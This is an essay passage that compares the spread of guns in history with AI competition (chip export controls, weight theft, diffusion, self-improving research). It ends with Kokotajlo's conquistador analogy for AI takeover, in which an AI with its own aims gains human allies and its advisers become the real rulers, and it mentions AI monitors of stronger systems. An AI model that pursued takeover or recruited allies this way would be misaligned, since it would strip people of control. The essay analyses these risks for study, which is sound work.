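In the sixteenth century, skilled men often left the leader for a follower that paid better, as two gem-cutters did when they deserted to the zamorin of Calicut. In AI, the leading companies pay more. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move from leading companies to smaller rivals, but others move the opposite way, so hiring helps the followers less than it helped Calicut.

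Followers in AI also depend less on individual experts than gunmakers did, because much of the relevant knowledge is public. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months. Knowing that a rival has succeeded helps a great deal, because a research team can then commit its money to one approach instead of spreading it over ten. The zamorin knew that good cannon were possible, since Portuguese ships had fired them at his city, but he still needed founders to make his own.

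Spies could also steal a closed model's weights. The nearest precedent is a captured cannon, except that a thief could run as many copies of the model as he had chips for. The new owner of either would not learn from it how to make a better one. When Kong Youde joined the Manchus in 1633, he brought both cannon and trained gunners, and the gunners were probably the more lasting gain. A company that obtained a rival's weights and hired some of its researchers would be in a similar position. It might match the rival almost at once, but would fall behind again unless it also had the computing power to train a successor.

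### Saltpetre and chips

Computing power is the resource that governments have tried hardest to withhold. In October 2022, the United States imposed controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese companies have kept going by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and using each chip more efficiently. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power.

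AI depends on advanced chips as gunpowder depended on saltpetre. But many countries could produce some saltpetre themselves, whereas only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The colonial bans on selling guns failed largely because there were so many independent sellers, so a chip ban should be easier to enforce. Such a ban still leaks, because buyers can resell the chips or rent them out.

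A ban on new chips works more like a ban on new muskets than a ban on saltpetre, because a chip lasts for years, while soldiers used up saltpetre with every shot. A ban on new muskets took effect slowly because the old ones kept firing. But AI chips become outdated much faster than muskets, whereas a fifty-year-old musket was nearly as good as a new one. American companies are also adding computing power rapidly, so a country that only keeps the chips it has falls further behind every year.

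Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is much less sure about later, when China may be making more of its own chips. France likewise turned to producing its own saltpetre after Britain took over Bihar's. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls, China's still immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation could together widen the gap to nine months.

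### Drill and the reorganisation of firms

A state could buy muskets much faster than it could form drilled infantry, which Horowitz's theory explains by the money and reorganisation required. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about technologies with many uses, such as electricity. He finds that the greatest economic benefits went to the countries where these technologies spread most widely, not necessarily to the one that invented them or led in the newest industry. Spreading them took decades, because countries had to train large numbers of ordinary engineers and firms had to change how they worked.

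If AI follows this pattern, being six months behind on the best model may matter less than being ten years behind in using the technology. Many businesses do not need the best model. The technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Using another model for routine tasks can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Judged by useful work, the followers may have reached mass use only recently.

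The comparison with drill is weaker where a few people can do a great deal of harm. Maurice of Nassau had to train thousands of men before he could use the countermarch in battle, but one person can run a model that finds security flaws in software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, and that it did so for six releases of the browser at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Such attacks are dangerous even if no army or firm reorganises to use them. Also, every new regiment had to learn to drill, whereas a firm that has taught an AI system to do a job can run a thousand copies of it if it has enough chips.

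### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

So far the comparison has been between rivals that have time to respond. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) covers cases where the weaker side ran out of time. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had destroyed the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at their first meeting and took control of the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized a chain of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years.

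Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque did not have overwhelmingly better technology than their enemies. Arquebuses were slow to reload and the Spaniards did most of their fighting with swords, while some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of dealing with unfamiliar societies. Pizarro could also learn from Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor hostage a decade earlier. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer far larger states quickly, so an AI system would not need godlike technology to take over the world.

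The most common objection is that disease had weakened the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of Tenochtitlan before the final siege, and an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war shortly before Pizarro arrived. When Matthew Barnett and others raised this with Kokotajlo, he at first limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who had no help from epidemics. Disease is harder to discount in Mexico and Peru. Even if it had removed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, but an army that has lost its commanders and its food supply is much weaker than its numbers suggest.

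Local allies are a more serious problem for the idea that a small force conquered the Aztecs. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Native soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo accounts for these allies in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later in 2020, by describing conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings more allies for the next fight. In the discussion afterwards, he put Native allies at 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Others replied that the peoples of Mexico were already looking for allies against one another, and that the Spanish at first ruled through existing local elites. On this view, Cortés succeeded less by defeating an empire with 500 men than by joining a war against it and ending up in charge.

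The cases are also unusually favourable to invaders. Kokotajlo denies picking only successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Elsewhere, small European forces often lost. Chinese ships drove off the Portuguese near Canton in 1522, and the East India Company had to beg the Mughal emperor's pardon in 1690. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. In all three places the defenders had cannon. The Aztecs and Incas had no guns, steel or horses, so the gap was much larger than "modest". Kokotajlo answers that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good. That is a fair point about armour, but not about horses or steel swords.

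### Manco Inca's horses

The Incas began to adopt Spanish weapons. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and in 1536 besieged them in Cuzco, the capital. According to Kokotajlo, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. They also captured horses and guns. According to a Spaniard who was there, Manco directed his men from horseback with a lance in his hand when the Spaniards attacked his stronghold at Ollantaytambo. Some of his soldiers fired captured arquebuses in that battle.

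The Incas adopted guns quickly compared with other followers. Manco's men were using them about four years after Pizarro reached Peru, whereas the Mohawks took thirty years to do so after first facing them. But the Incas had no workshops to make more guns and no reliable source of powder, and they had captured too few horses to form a cavalry. They had also lost control of much of the country and its people. Manco failed to retake Cuzco and withdrew to the mountains, where his successors held out until 1572.

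A lag of four years was too long for the Incas, though an Ottoman lag of more than fifty years in first using guns had done little harm. The harm depended on what the leader could do in the meantime. Pizarro seized the emperor at their first meeting and used him to control the empire before anyone could copy Spanish weapons. A six-month lag in AI would matter similarly if the leader could do something in that time that its rivals could not reverse, such as disabling their weapons or AI research. Otherwise, the followers would have the same abilities six months later.

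### When the technology improves itself

Muskets did not help gunmakers design better muskets. The closest parallel in the firearms record to a lead that reinforces itself is financial. After 1765 the East India Company used taxes from Bengal to pay an army that conquered more territory, which brought in more tax.

AI could widen leads more directly, because companies use their models to write code and do research for the next generation. The company with the best models and the most chips to run them on would gain most. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Even a small difference in the speed of improvement would add up. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's ability, which puts the follower four months behind. AI research then helps the leader double its ability every three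 months, while the follower still takes four. After a year, the leader's ability has grown 16-fold and the follower's 8-fold, so the leader has four times the follower's ability and the follower is six months behind.

The calculation assumes that the follower gets no faster, which is unlikely. Within months, the follower will have models as good as the leader's present ones and can use them for its own research. It can also keep copying the leader's published ideas and training on the answers of the leader's models. Computing power may limit how far either side can speed up, because AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and even a clever AI research assistant has to wait for the results. But a leader that keeps its best model for internal use gains from it before anyone else can learn from it. The measurements leave out unreleased models, so in that case they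 would omit the models that mattered most.

### When people are the followers

These comparisons concern gaps between groups of people. A state that is behind can buy, hire, copy or steal what the leader has, and so gain an ability that its own people control. A gap between people and an AI system with its own aims would not close in the same way, because copying the system would produce a second one that people might be no better able to control.

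The rulers who came closest to facing this problem depended on armed men they could not control. Sindhia's British officers left him when war with the Company began, and the Janissaries deposed one sultan after another. But Sindhia could have trained Indians for the senior posts, and Mahmud II eventually destroyed the Janissaries with troops who obeyed him. People cannot train themselves to think as fast as a machine, though they might use AI systems they trust to watch over stronger ones. Whether that works depends on whether the systems doing the watching are trustworthy, a question with no real equivalent in the spread of guns.

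Kokotajlo's point about allies is more useful here than his point about technology. He suggests that a takeover might look more like a struggle between groups of people, some with AI advisers who gradually become the real rulers, than a war between humans and robots. A system that began with few resources would need people to act for it, just as Cortés needed allies. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help him against an empire that had fought them for generations. They kept some privileges afterwards, but they had helped put all of central Mexico, including themselves, under Spanish rule.
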